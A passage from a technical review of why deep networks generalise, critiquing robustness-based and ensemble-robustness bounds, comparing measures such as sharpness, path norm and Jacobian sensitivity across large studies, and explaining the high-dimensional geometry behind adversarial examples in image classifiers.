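The lesson is sensible, but the formula's middle term is too small. Suppose 94% of the networks are right about every input, while the other 6% are right only about their training inputs. With a single cell, $\bar\epsilon$ is 0.06 and the variance is about 0.056. For a very large training set, the formula then limits the gap to about 24 percentage points with 95% confidence, yet 6% of the networks have a gap of 100 points. Chebyshev's inequality, the usual justification for such a term, would use the standard deviation, about 0.24 here. A simpler fix is to replace the first two terms with $20\bar\epsilon$, since at most 5% of the networks can have an average largest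 change above that value.

Theorem 1 has a more serious problem. For losses between 0 and 1, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$|\text{gap}|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\bar\epsilon+2/m}{\delta}}$$

With 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the bound is 2.8 points if $\bar\epsilon=0$ and 45 points if $\bar\epsilon=0.01$, and it becomes vacuous at about $\bar\epsilon=0.05$. But the number of cells is missing from the bound, and without it the theorem is false.

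Ordinary digital images provide a counterexample that is not in the paper. Each pixel takes one of 256 values, so the number of possible labelled images is enormous but finite, and each can have its own cell. No cell then contains two different examples, so the loss can't change within a cell, and $\bar\epsilon=0$ for every algorithm. Theorem 1 then implies a gap of at most 2.8 points for any algorithm trained on 50,000 images, but the Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels had a gap of 90 points.

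Feng and colleagues say they hide the dependence on $K$ inside $\bar\epsilon$. That can't work in general, because $\bar\epsilon$ falls as the cells get smaller and more numerous, whereas the penalty for having many cells has to rise. The proof loses $K$ in a lemma that treats the network as fixed while redrawing the training set. But the network depends on the training set, which is what makes generalisation hard to prove. Theorem 2 does include $K$, and with one cell per image its last term is extremely large, as it should be. The argument for ensemble robustness therefore has to rest on the lemma and on a repaired Theorem 2.

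### When every network is fragile

The average sensitivity over networks is the mean of each network's sensitivity at its own worst input. Averaging therefore lowers the measured sensitivity only if some of the networks are robust. It makes no difference whether the networks share a weakness or each has its own.

Suppose that ten networks all classify a training image correctly, that its cell contains 1,000 equally likely inputs, and that each network misclassifies exactly one of them:

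| Way of measuring the change in loss | Each network fails on a different input | All ten fail on the same input |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change for each network, then the average over networks (ensemble robustness) | 1 | 1 |
| Average over networks for each input, then the largest of these | 0.1 | 1 |
| Average over both networks and inputs | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Ordinary image classifiers are like these ten networks. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every network and every image they tried, so $\bar\epsilon$ is close to 1 when the cells are large enough to contain such examples, and is then no better than the quantity it was meant to replace.

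Feng and colleagues' informal argument fits the second row of the table better than the first. They reason that an example which defeats one network is unlikely to defeat most of the others. If so, the second-row value is small even when every network is fragile. When averaged over networks, the mean loss in a cell differs from the loss on the training example by at most this value. The lemma's bound on the average gap therefore still holds with this smaller number in place of $\bar\epsilon$, provided positive and negative gaps are allowed to cancel.

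Their first experiment also measures something like the second row. They trained four small networks on MNIST and made adversarial versions of test images for a given network. They showed these images to that same network, then to one drawn at random from ten training runs.

| Hidden layers | Error on unaltered images | Error on altered images, same network | Error on altered images, randomly drawn network |
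|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 units | 0.84% | 2.10% | 0.86% |
| 2 of 200 units | 0.71% | 1.94% | 0.87% |
| 3 of 100 units | 0.51% | 1.68% | 0.45% |
| 3 of 200 units | 0.38% | 1.54% | 0.35% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that deep learning is not robust but is ensemble robust. Their evidence is that these particular changes rarely carried over from one network to another. Each of the ten networks might still have had its own adversarial examples, and their ensemble robustness, as defined, would then have been poor. The changes were also very weak. They raised the error of the network they were made for to about 2%, whereas those of Szegedy and colleagues raised a similar network's error to 100%.

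Larger changes do carry over to other networks. The scaled-up changes of Szegedy and colleagues made a network trained on different digits misclassify images 43% of the time, so for changes of that size even the second-row quantity must be around 0.4 on average. An attacker who targeted many networks at once could presumably push it higher. Networks trained on similar data share many weaknesses, probably because they rely on the same image features.

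So the robustness argument still fails when randomness in training is taken into account. This is unsurprising, since networks from separate runs generalise about equally well and each one already has the gap that needs explaining. In the experiment above, the error on unaltered images was the same to within 0.02 points whether Feng and colleagues used one fixed network or drew one at random.

### Measured ensemble robustness and test error

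Zahavy and colleagues also report a strong correlation between ensemble robustness and generalisation across different training methods and network designs. This evidence doesn't depend on the theorems. Nobody can search a whole cell for its worst input, so in the first version of the paper they estimated ensemble robustness with a first-order attack, of which the fast gradient sign method is one form.

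The number they computed there differs slightly from the one in the definition. For each network they took the largest change in loss over all the training images, then averaged over ten training runs. A single vulnerable image among tens of thousands can therefore determine a network's value. The abstract of the later version describes a third quantity, a sensitivity "bounded in average over training examples". The maximum and the average over images can differ widely, because a network may be very fragile around one image in a thousand and steady around the rest.

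Feng and colleagues compared seven training methods on MNIST. For a network with two convolutional layers, the test errors were as follows:

| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.89% |
| Prioritised sweeping (chooses which examples to train on more often) | 0.82% |
| Stochastic gradient descent with dropout | 0.78% |
| Prioritised sweeping with dropout | 0.74% |
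| Adversarial training, three variants | 0.65% to 0.67% |

The adversarially trained networks had both the lowest test error and the lowest measured sensitivity, at every size of attack. It is hard to tell whether the lower sensitivity caused the lower error. Adversarial training is designed to lower the same sensitivity that Feng and colleagues measured, but it also trains the network on many altered copies of the training images, which might improve its predictions for other reasons.

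They explain the benefit of dropout with a further theorem, whose bound contains the term $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/L}$ for a network with $L$ layers. The theorem assumes that changing the random choices in one layer changes the loss by at most $L^{-3/4}$. If this holds, the theorem suggests that depth helps. For ten layers and 95% confidence, that term alone adds 77 percentage points to the bound.

### Averaging over inputs

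In the table of ten networks, only the third row has small values whether or not the networks share their weaknesses. Averaging over inputs makes those values small.

The largest study of this kind is by Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. They looked at how the probabilities that a network assigns to the classes respond to tiny changes in the input. If $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$ and $x_j$ the value of pixel $j$, the slopes $J_{ij}=\partial p_i/\partial x_j$ form a matrix called the Jacobian. Its Frobenius norm combines all the slopes into one number:

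$$\|J(x)\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}(x)^2}$$

Adding Gaussian noise of small variance $v$ to every pixel changes the probabilities by an average squared distance of about $v\,\|J(x)\|_F^2$. The norm therefore measures sensitivity to random noise, not to a deliberately chosen change. Novak and colleagues average the norm over the test images, which requires no labels.

Although the norm averages over directions, a network with a low norm at some image is also insensitive there to tiny adversarial changes, because the slope in the most harmful direction cannot exceed the norm. With ten classes, that slope is also at least a third of the norm, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and so can vary in only nine independent ways. Novak and colleagues cropped their CIFAR-10 images to 1,728 pixel values, so a random change of the same length moves the probabilities by only about 1/42 of the norm.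 The worst direction is therefore at least 14 times as effective as a random one.

The slope at an image can greatly underestimate the effect of a larger change. Suppose there are two classes and the network's raw score for the correct one is ahead by 10. The softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities, gives the correct class a probability of 0.99995, and small changes in the lead barely affect it. If a chosen change to the image steadily reduces the lead by 12, to −2, the slope at the starting point predicts a drop in probability of about 0.0005. The actual drop is 0.88, to a probability of 0.12. A confident network can therefore have a tiny Jacobian norm at an image even when there is an adversarial example a short distance away.

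### What Novak and colleagues found

Novak and colleagues trained more than 335,000 fully connected networks with a wide range of widths, depths, optimisers and learning rates. Except where they used data augmentation, they compared only networks that fitted all or nearly all of their training images. These networks have almost no training error, so each one's generalisation gap is nearly equal to its test error.

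They first moved the input of an MNIST network along a closed curve through three training digits. The norm fell sharply near each digit and rose in between, though it rose less when the three digits belonged to the same class, presumably because blends of two 4s look more like real digits than blends of a 4 and a 7. Along random curves that passed near no digits, the norm stayed high. Training had made the network less sensitive near the data but left it sensitive elsewhere. A worst-case measure over all possible images would not show this difference.

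They then trained networks in pairs that differed in a single respect:

| Change | Generalisation gap | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels instead of random ones | smaller | smaller |
| Randomly shifted and flipped training images | smaller | smaller |
| ReLU units instead of units whose output levels off | smaller | smaller |
| Small batches instead of the full training set at each step | smaller | smaller |

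The norm passes the random-label test and changes with both the data and the training. It also correlated with the generalisation gap on every data set tested, across networks that differed in many ways at once. Among 2,160 networks that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly, the one that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest network that could fit the data. Unlike most of the capacity and compression bounds, which favour small networks, the norm favours large networks when they generalise better.

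Novak and colleagues also measured sensitivity by counting how often ReLU units switch on or off as an image slides sideways. This count didn't generally correlate with the generalisation gap across networks of different sizes, because larger networks have more units to switch.

### Sensitivity and confidence

The Jacobian norm might track test error for a less interesting reason, namely that it is large where the network is undecided and small where it is confident. Novak and colleagues show that, if the slopes of the raw scores are roughly the same size everywhere, the norm of the slopes for the correct class is approximately proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that class. This product is 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 or 0.01.

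A network that is certain about its training images but often undecided on test images will tend to make more errors on the test images. The correlation may therefore reflect the network's confidence on new images as much as any geometric stability around them. Two observations by Novak and colleagues support this interpretation. The slopes of the raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, predicted test performance less well. Among individual test images, those with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some that the network misclassified confidently had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than correctly classified images.

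They claim a correlation, not a bound, and acknowledge that it leaves much unexplained. They suggest that the true rule for classifying photographs is robust to small changes, so a preference for robust functions suits the task. They don't know why large networks end up with less sensitive functions, but they conjecture that large networks have more robust solutions available, while small networks need extreme weights to fit the data. They tested only fully connected networks, which are much less accurate on photographs than convolutional ones.

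Low sensitivity around a test image also isn't enough to make the prediction correct. A new photograph of a frog isn't a training photograph plus a little noise, and a network could classify it as a truck with an output that barely changes nearby. Something has to connect the new image to the training images, as Xu and Mannor's cells did.

### Bounds that average within cells

Than and colleagues keep the cells and replace the maximum. They derive three bounds by giving up progressively less of the exact expression for the gap, which weights the average loss $a_k$ of new examples in each cell by the cell's share $m_k/m$ of the training examples. Each is the sum of a main term and an uncertainty term, which allows for chance differences between the cells' frequencies and their probabilities. The main terms are:

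- the training error plus $\sum_k\frac{m_k}{m}\epsilon_k$, where $\epsilon_k$ is the largest change in loss between a training example in cell $k$ and any other example there;
- the training error plus $\sum_k\frac{m_k}{m}\bar\epsilon_k$, where $\bar\epsilon_k$ is the average size of that change;
- $\sum_k\frac{m_k}{m}a_k$, which is simply the average loss of new examples, weighted by where the training examples fall.

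All three apply to a single trained network and assume nothing about the algorithm that produced it. The first already solves the problem with the Bayes classifier. If the classes overlap on 1% of the examples, the cells in the overlap can add only about 0.01 to the main term, whereas they would add 1 in Xu and Mannor's version.

Than and colleagues calculated the bounds for the same 20 ImageNet networks as before, with 10,000 cells and 99% confidence:

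| Bound | Range over the 20 networks | ResNet-18 | Swin Transformer B V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change over all cells | 133.7% to 152.7% | 152.7% | 134.5% |
| Largest change in each cell, averaged over cells | 133.3% to 152.7% | 152.7% | 134.2% |
| Average change in each cell | 55.1% to 91.7% | 91.7% | 55.1% |
| Average loss in each cell | 44.4% to 62.5% | 62.5% | 44.4% |
| Test error | 15.9% to 30.2% | 30.2% | 15.9% |

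Averaging over cells made almost no difference, because nearly every cell contained both a correctly classified photograph and a misclassified one. Averaging over the inputs within a cell brought every bound below 100%. The two averaged bounds also ranked the networks in nearly the same order as their test accuracy, with correlations of −0.979 and −0.993. Few other bounds are non-vacuous for large networks without compression or added noise.

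### How much the cells contribute

The averages $\bar\epsilon_k$ and $a_k$ depend on the unknown distribution, so Than and colleagues estimated them from the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, which was not used to fit the weights. They list this as a limitation, and it means that the last main term is little more than the error on held-out images. For ResNet-18, the term is 31.0% and the validation error is 30.2%.

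An ordinary held-out test gives a tighter bound. With 50,000 images and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.7 points to ResNet-18's measured error, for an upper bound of 30.9%, if nobody used those images to choose the network. The bound with cells adds more than 31 points and gives 62.5%.

We can also check whether the closeness of paired images matters in the other averaged bound. ResNet-18 gets 21.2% of its training images wrong, as calculated from the main terms in the paper. Suppose we pair a random training image with an unrelated new one, and assume an error rate of 31.0% on new images. The network is then right about one image and wrong about the other with probability $0.212\times0.690+0.788\times0.310$, or 39.1%. Adding the training error gives 60.3%, compared with the 60.2% that Than and colleagues report for pairs of images from the same cell. For the Swin Transformer,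 the same calculation gives 27.0%, which matches the reported value.

Sharing a cell therefore has no visible effect on whether the network treats two photographs alike. The bound is non-vacuous because it includes the error on held-out images, not because nearby photographs have similar losses.

Smaller cells might bring out such an effect, at a price. Than and colleagues varied the number of cells for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a validation error of 5.8%:

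| Cells | Main term with the largest change | Main term with the average change | Main term with the average loss | Uncertainty term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 6% | 1% | 1.8 points |
| 500 | 94% | 6% | 1% | 15.8 points |
| 1,000 | 87% | 6% | 1% | 35.3 points |
| 10,000 | 28% | 5% | 1% | 229.9 points |

The fall from 100% to 28% in the second column is weak evidence of local robustness. With 10,000 validation images spread over 10,000 cells, each cell holds about one image, and the largest of one or two measurements is a poor estimate of the worst case in the cell. An attack on the network would probably bring the figure back up to about 100%. The worst-case bound is vacuous in every row anyway, because the uncertainty term grows faster than the main term shrinks.

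The fourth column contains estimates, which can be far from guaranteed bounds. With 100 cells, adding the uncertainty term to the average loss gives an upper bound of about 2.8% on the error of a network that got 5.8% of the validation images wrong. Than and colleagues acknowledge that this quantity tends to be too low, possibly because the estimate included training images, since 578 errors among 60,000 training and validation images is about 1%.

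The theorem is sound, and it answers the objection that adversarial examples raise against Xu and Mannor, because a network can be fragile near every image and still have a low bound. But when the average is taken over new examples from the true distribution, it already contains most of what the bound is supposed to predict. On-average stability and weak robustness had the same problem. The Jacobian norm is less circular because it uses random noise instead of new photographs and needs no labels, but for the same reason it gives no guarantee.

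The measures differ in where they take a maximum and where an average:

| Measure | Inputs near an example | Examples | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Mannor's $\epsilon$ | largest change | largest | every network the algorithm might return |
| Ensemble robustness as defined | largest change, found separately for each network | largest | average |
| Ensemble robustness as measured | largest change that a first-order attack finds | largest, found separately for each network | average of ten training runs |
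| Than and colleagues, worst case | largest change | largest within a cell, then the average over cells | one network |
| Than and colleagues, average case | average change | average | one network |
| Novak and colleagues' Jacobian norm | average over random directions, for very small changes | average over test images | one design at a time, usually averaged over eight runs |

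## Comparing the proposed measures on trained networks

Papers that propose a measure of generalisation usually test it on a small set of networks, which leaves open whether it works on others. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and computed about 40 measures for each, including capacity, norm and PAC-Bayes bounds and several kinds of sharpness.

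### How to score a measure

Almost all the bounds are vacuous for such networks, so Jiang and colleagues ignored their values and asked only whether each measure ranks networks in the order of their generalisation gaps. Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$ scores this by going through every pair of networks. A pair is correct if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{correct pairs}-\text{incorrect pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

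Suppose four networks have these values:

| Network | Generalisation gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points | 3 |
| B | 12 points | 5 |
| C | 15 points | 4 |
| D | 20 points | 9 |

The measure orders five of the six pairs correctly and reverses B and C, so $\tau=(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and guessing scores about 0.

A measure can do well on this test even if it has little to do with generalisation. In this collection, deeper networks nearly always had smaller gaps, so a measure that detected depth and otherwise guessed would get $\tau=0.362$. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a stricter score, $\Psi$, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting. They computed $\tau$ for each group of such networks, averaged the results for each setting, and then averaged over the settings. The measure that detects only depth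 gets just 0.11 on this score.

The main collection has 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values each of depth, width, batch size, learning rate, dropout rate, weight decay and optimiser. Training stopped when the loss reached 0.01. If it had stopped after a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted their data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the gap. Jiang and colleagues also kept the share of random labels fixed. Zhao and Zhang varied it in their later study of active units, which is the weakness of that study.

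### Which measures ranked the networks correctly

| Measure | $\tau$ over all pairs | $\Psi$, one setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| PAC-Bayes bound with a prior centred on zero | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Training loss | 0.149 | 0.147 |
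| Length of the weight vector | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| True gap with random noise of 2 points added | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The best measure is the smallest fraction at which the most damaging change to the weights raises the training error to 10%, when each weight can change by at most that fraction of its own size. Its $\Psi$ of 0.516 means it ranked about 76% of the pairs correctly, slightly more than the true gap did with two points of noise added. The rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used to argue against flatness does not affect percentage changes to the weights, which may be part of the reason this version did better than the plain one.

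The spectral-norm bound resembles the one by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, which separated real labels from random ones. In this comparison, the spectral-norm bound did worse than guessing for all seven settings. Depth is the clearest case, with a score of −0.908. Each added layer multiplies the bound by another norm, but the deeper networks generalised better. More dropout also reduced the generalisation gap but seems to have increased the norms. A measure that separates real labels from random ones therefore may not track the effects of ordinary changes in training.

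Jiang and colleagues also tried to get closer to causes. They calculated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a measure reveals about which of two networks has the larger gap, given one or two of the settings. Relative sharpness scored highest, at 0.054. The spectral-norm bound scored 0.036, above the path norm's 0.024, because the test ignores the direction of a relationship, so a measure that reliably ranks networks in the wrong order still counts as informative. All these scores are low, and they call their method only a small step towards finding causes.

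### Asking for success in every setting

A measure's average performance can hide cases where it fails completely. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue that a theory should be judged by its worst prediction within the range it is meant to cover. They compared two designs at a time, identical except for one setting, and trained each design ten times with different random seeds, giving 100 pairs of networks per comparison. A measure's sign-error is the share of these pairs that it ranks wrongly, and its robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in any comparison.

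"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, using about 1.6 million rankings in all. Every measure had a robust sign-error of 100%, compared with 50% for random guessing. This means that for each measure, at least one change to the training moved the measure and the gap in opposite directions with every random seed.

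This criterion is strict, since a measure fails if even one of many comparisons goes wrong. Dziugaite and colleagues start from this result and examine one setting at a time. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. The exceptions included bounds based on products of weight norms, which sometimes grew with the training set, mainly in shallow and narrow networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had found the same fault in a separate analysis.

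The effect of depth was much harder to predict. Many measures failed in most of the comparisons, though a few based on PAC-Bayes bounds did better. One of these, a form of flatness relative to the size of the weights, worked well when depth increased from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10. No measure was robust to changes in width either, but there was little to predict, since only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference in the gap larger than the random variation between runs.

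The two studies had different results for the learning rate. Norm-based measures did best in the comparisons by Dziugaite and colleagues, but in the earlier study the spectral-norm bound scored −0.665 for this setting and relative sharpness scored 0.762. Most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout and none in the later study did, so a measure's success seems to depend on the networks tested.

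### Measures that change when the error does not

Both studies look only at whether a measure goes up or down. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, also look at how far it moves. They call a measure fragile if small changes to training hardly affect the network's performance but greatly affect the measure.

The path norm is one of their main examples. To compute it, one squares every weight, multiplies the squares along each path from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root. Rescaling one layer against the next leaves it unchanged, so it avoids the problem that Dinh and colleagues found with flatness. It also had a positive score for all seven settings in the study by Jiang and colleagues. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST with training sets of 100 to 50,000 images and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate:

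| Optimiser | Learning rate | Approximate path norm | As the training set grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent with momentum | 0.01 | 100,000 at first | falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | 0.1 | doesn't move steadily in one direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 at first | falls about ten-thousandfold |

The test error was similar in all three cases. In another experiment, a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate reversed whether the path norm rose or fell as more of the labels were corrupted. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm rose from about 0.01 to 1 during training and was still rising after the network had fitted every training image.

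Networks trained with different optimisers can have similar test errors but make different predictions, so one could argue that a good measure should differ between them. Zhang and Louis address this objection by constructing networks with identical predictions. In many networks with normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights by ten changes no prediction. They prove that replacing a fixed learning rate with an exponentially increasing one, and adjusting the weight decay to match, gives the same function at every step but with ever larger weights. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights then grows without limit, even though the test error at each step is the same as with the fixed rate.

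The PAC-Bayes measure centred on the origin, which compares the length of the weight vector with how much noise the weights tolerate, is less sensitive to such adjustments. However, with the network and training settings held fixed, it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is far harder to learn and its error falls more slowly as the training set grows.

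Zhang and Louis also question the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. As the training set grew, the compressed network's training error rose towards its test error, while the divergence term hardly changed. The bound divides the divergence by the number of examples, so a flat divergence is not necessarily a fault. But the rise in training error supports the worry that these bounds are tight partly because they include the errors of a poor compressed network.

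The best measure in these tests was the bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training labels, which Valle-Pérez and Louis had used earlier. It put the three data sets in the right order, followed the different rates at which their errors fell, and rose smoothly as labels became more corrupted. However, Zhang and Louis estimate the probability with a Gaussian process that stands in for the network's design, not from the trained network, so the bound is the same whichever optimiser or learning rate one uses. It therefore can't explain why one way of training works better than another, or what a network gains by learning its own features. They present it as a reference point for testing other measures.

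Stability alone is also weak evidence that a measure is useful. The number of weights is among the most stable measures, but in the study by Jiang and colleagues it ranked networks of different depths in the wrong order in about 95% of comparisons.

### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that when a network is large enough, no measure that uses only the training set, the learned function and the hypothesis class can work for all data.

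A simple case shows why. Suppose there are 100,000 images, a coin toss decides the true label of each, and the training set contains half of them. The network can produce any labelling. Compare two algorithms that both fit the training set perfectly:

- one has the true labelling built in, like Kawaguchi and colleagues' look-up algorithm, so its error is zero;
- the other guesses the labels of the 50,000 images it hasn't seen and gets half of those wrong, so its error is about 25%.

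In both cases the measure receives 50,000 randomly labelled images and a function that agrees with them and looks random everywhere else. This information doesn't distinguish the two algorithms. An estimate of 12.5% would be wrong by 12.5 percentage points for both, and any other estimate would be further off for one of them. An upper bound that holds for the guessing algorithm must be about 25%, which is far too high for the other.

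The theorem covers any class of large VC dimension $d$ and any training set of at most $d/2$ examples. It shows that no estimate can work for every algorithm and every distribution if it must come within about one eighth of the true error with a probability much above one half. Modern networks easily meet the size condition, but the theorem also makes the stronger assumption that the labels may have any relation to the images. Gastpar and colleagues think the theorem applies to bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity, spectral norms and path norms, and to some PAC-Bayes bounds, but they acknowledge that other researchers may disagree.

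Knowing the learning algorithm can help in estimating its error, most obviously if it always returns the same function. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm does well on certain families of problems, no method can estimate its error accurately on all problems.

The example uses inputs that are lists of $d$ whole numbers from 0 to 10. The label is the remainder when a weighted sum of these numbers is divided by 11. Any two different sets of weights give the same label for only one input in eleven, so a learned rule is either perfect or wrong 91% of the time. An algorithm might favour some of these rules and return a favoured one whenever it fits the data. With fewer than $d$ examples, a different rule could have produced the same data. Even someone who knows the algorithm completely can then estimate its error to within 45 percentage points at most 60% of the time, compared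 with 50% for choosing between 0 and 91% by coin toss.

A theorem can avoid this limit by specifying the distributions for which its bound is tight, or by making assumptions about the algorithm that rule out the trade-off, in which case the algorithm can't learn some families of problems. The result doesn't rule out a tight bound for photographs and stochastic gradient descent, and it doesn't affect bounds already found to be non-vacuous in a particular case. But it does mean that an explanation of why deep networks generalise has to include something about the data or the training.

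### Predicting the error and explaining it

Held-out images predict the error better than any of these measures, usually to within half a percentage point with 10,000 images, but they don't explain it. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the measured error depends on every detail of the trained weights and the data, and call a bound based on it "essentially silent" as a theory. VC dimension depends on almost none of these details and makes wrong predictions about width and depth. They argue that a useful theory must lie between these extremes, giving up some precision to depend on fewer details.

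Predicting error well from few details still doesn't show that a measure causes the error. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, which finds the shortest weight vector that separates two classes by a fixed margin. A valid bound on its error depends on the length of this vector, and the bound may track the true error well across data sets. But doubling the vector after training changes none of the machine's predictions. The length results from how well separated the classes are, so it can predict the error without influencing it.

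Göring and colleagues (2026) applied the nearest-neighbour part of their representation-based bound alone to eight pretrained networks on ImageNet. The resulting bounds ranged from 23.1% to 46.8%. Each is the error on about 10,000 held-out images plus an allowance for chance, so the bounds necessarily put the eight classifiers in the order of their errors. The rank correlation is therefore 1, which counts as excellent prediction by these standards.

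The full bound is more informative because one can measure its parts separately. Göring and colleagues report, for instance, that double descent arises in the final layer and not in the representation. Their experiment that destroyed the grouping of images by class also goes beyond correlation. However, if new images land near training images of the same class, most of the generalisation has already happened. The experiment shows where generalisation takes place but does not explain why training on some photographs of frogs also groups new ones together.

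*Neural Expansion* (2026) proposes a measure closer to the sensitivity of individual predictions, the generalisation interval, which is the distance one can move from an input in a given direction before the predicted class changes. In a small MNIST network, the average interval grew over ten epochs of training and had a correlation of 0.99 with test accuracy. This is weak evidence, because almost anything that rises steadily during training, including the number of epochs, would correlate with accuracy. The correlation also comes from one network at different times, whereas the large studies compared different networks after training. The paper reports that interventions on these intervals change how well a network generalises, which would be better evidence than the correlation.

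Between the first epoch and the fiftieth, the average interval rose from about 7 to 11.5. The intervals grew longer in the many directions to which the network's representation responds weakly, but shorter in the few to which it responds strongly. An attacker needs only one short interval, so a network can become steadier in most directions as it trains and still be easy to fool.

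## How correct predictions and nearby errors coexist

A network's test error is an average over inputs from the data source, while an attacker looks for the worst input close to a given one. Let $E$ be the set of inputs a classifier gets wrong. The expected error is $\mu(E)$, the probability that a new input falls in $E$. If an attacker can move any input by up to $\epsilon$, the inputs at risk are the set $E_\epsilon$ of all inputs within $\epsilon$ of $E$, and the error under attack is $\mu(E_\epsilon)$.

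A set can cover very little of a space and still be close to every point in it. If a sheet of paper is ruled with lines 0.001 millimetres wide and 1 millimetre apart, the lines cover 0.1% of the sheet, but no point is more than half a millimetre from one. A classifier that made errors only on the lines would be 99.9% accurate on points chosen at random, but its robust accuracy would be zero against an adversary who could move each point by half a millimetre.

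The lines have to be spread out carefully for this to work on a flat sheet, but almost any arrangement works in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Distance in many dimensions

A linear classifier might score a CIFAR-10 image by adding up its 3,072 pixel values, each with a weight of 1 or −1, and choose between two classes by the sign of the score. A standard limit for attacks on these images is a change of 8/255 to each pixel. If every pixel changes by that amount in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by $3{,}072\times8/255$, or about 96. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by only $\sqrt{3{,}072}\times8/255$, or about 1.7, which is 55 times less. Random changes of this size are therefore very unlikely to alter the classification of an image with a score of 20, but an attacker can alter it easily.

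Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this linear explanation of adversarial examples. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2015) gives a theoretical account of the same difference between random noise and adversarial changes for linear and quadratic classifiers.

The second example applies to any classifier, linear or not. Suppose the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, so that each coordinate is an independent number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical input then has a length of about 55. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, take as their starting point, limits how slowly a set can expand:

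$$\mu(E_\epsilon)\;\ge\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu(E))+\epsilon\big)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$. If the classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong, an attacker who can move inputs by 2.33 can reach an error from at least half of them, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$. An attacker who can move them by 4.65 can reach an error from at least 99%. These distances are 4% and 8% of the length of a typical input.

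The inequality becomes an equality when the errors fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. If 1% of inputs are errors, the boundary is 2.33 from the centre. Half of all inputs lie on the boundary's side of the centre, so each is within 2.33 of an error. For any other error set with the same probability, at least as many inputs lie within a given distance of an error. The distance of 2.33 is small compared with an input's length of 55 because the length comes from all 3,072 coordinates, while reaching the boundary depends only on the input's position in one direction.

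Only a small part of random noise lies along the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Noise of length 2.33 therefore moves an input only about 0.04 towards or away from the boundary, and raises the error rate from 1% to about 1.01%. The best attack of the same length raises the error rate to 50%.

Greater accuracy adds little robustness to attack. Reducing the error rate ten-thousandfold, from one per hundred inputs to one per million, could still leave half the inputs within a distance of 4.75 of an error. The classifier would then be only about twice as hard to attack.

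### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this geometry on trained networks. Their inputs were random points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task was to identify which sphere a point came from. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

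Gilmer and colleagues then attacked the network, moving points only along their own sphere so that the correct answer never changed. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The network's boundary looked almost perfect on a random flat slice through the space, but it was badly warped on slices that included an attack direction. When they repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

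A simpler network shows how such a boundary can still give correct answers. It squares its hidden units, and its decision depends on whether

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2$$

is above or below 1, where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is perfect only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2$, about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 numbers were outside this range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate at about $10^{-20}$.

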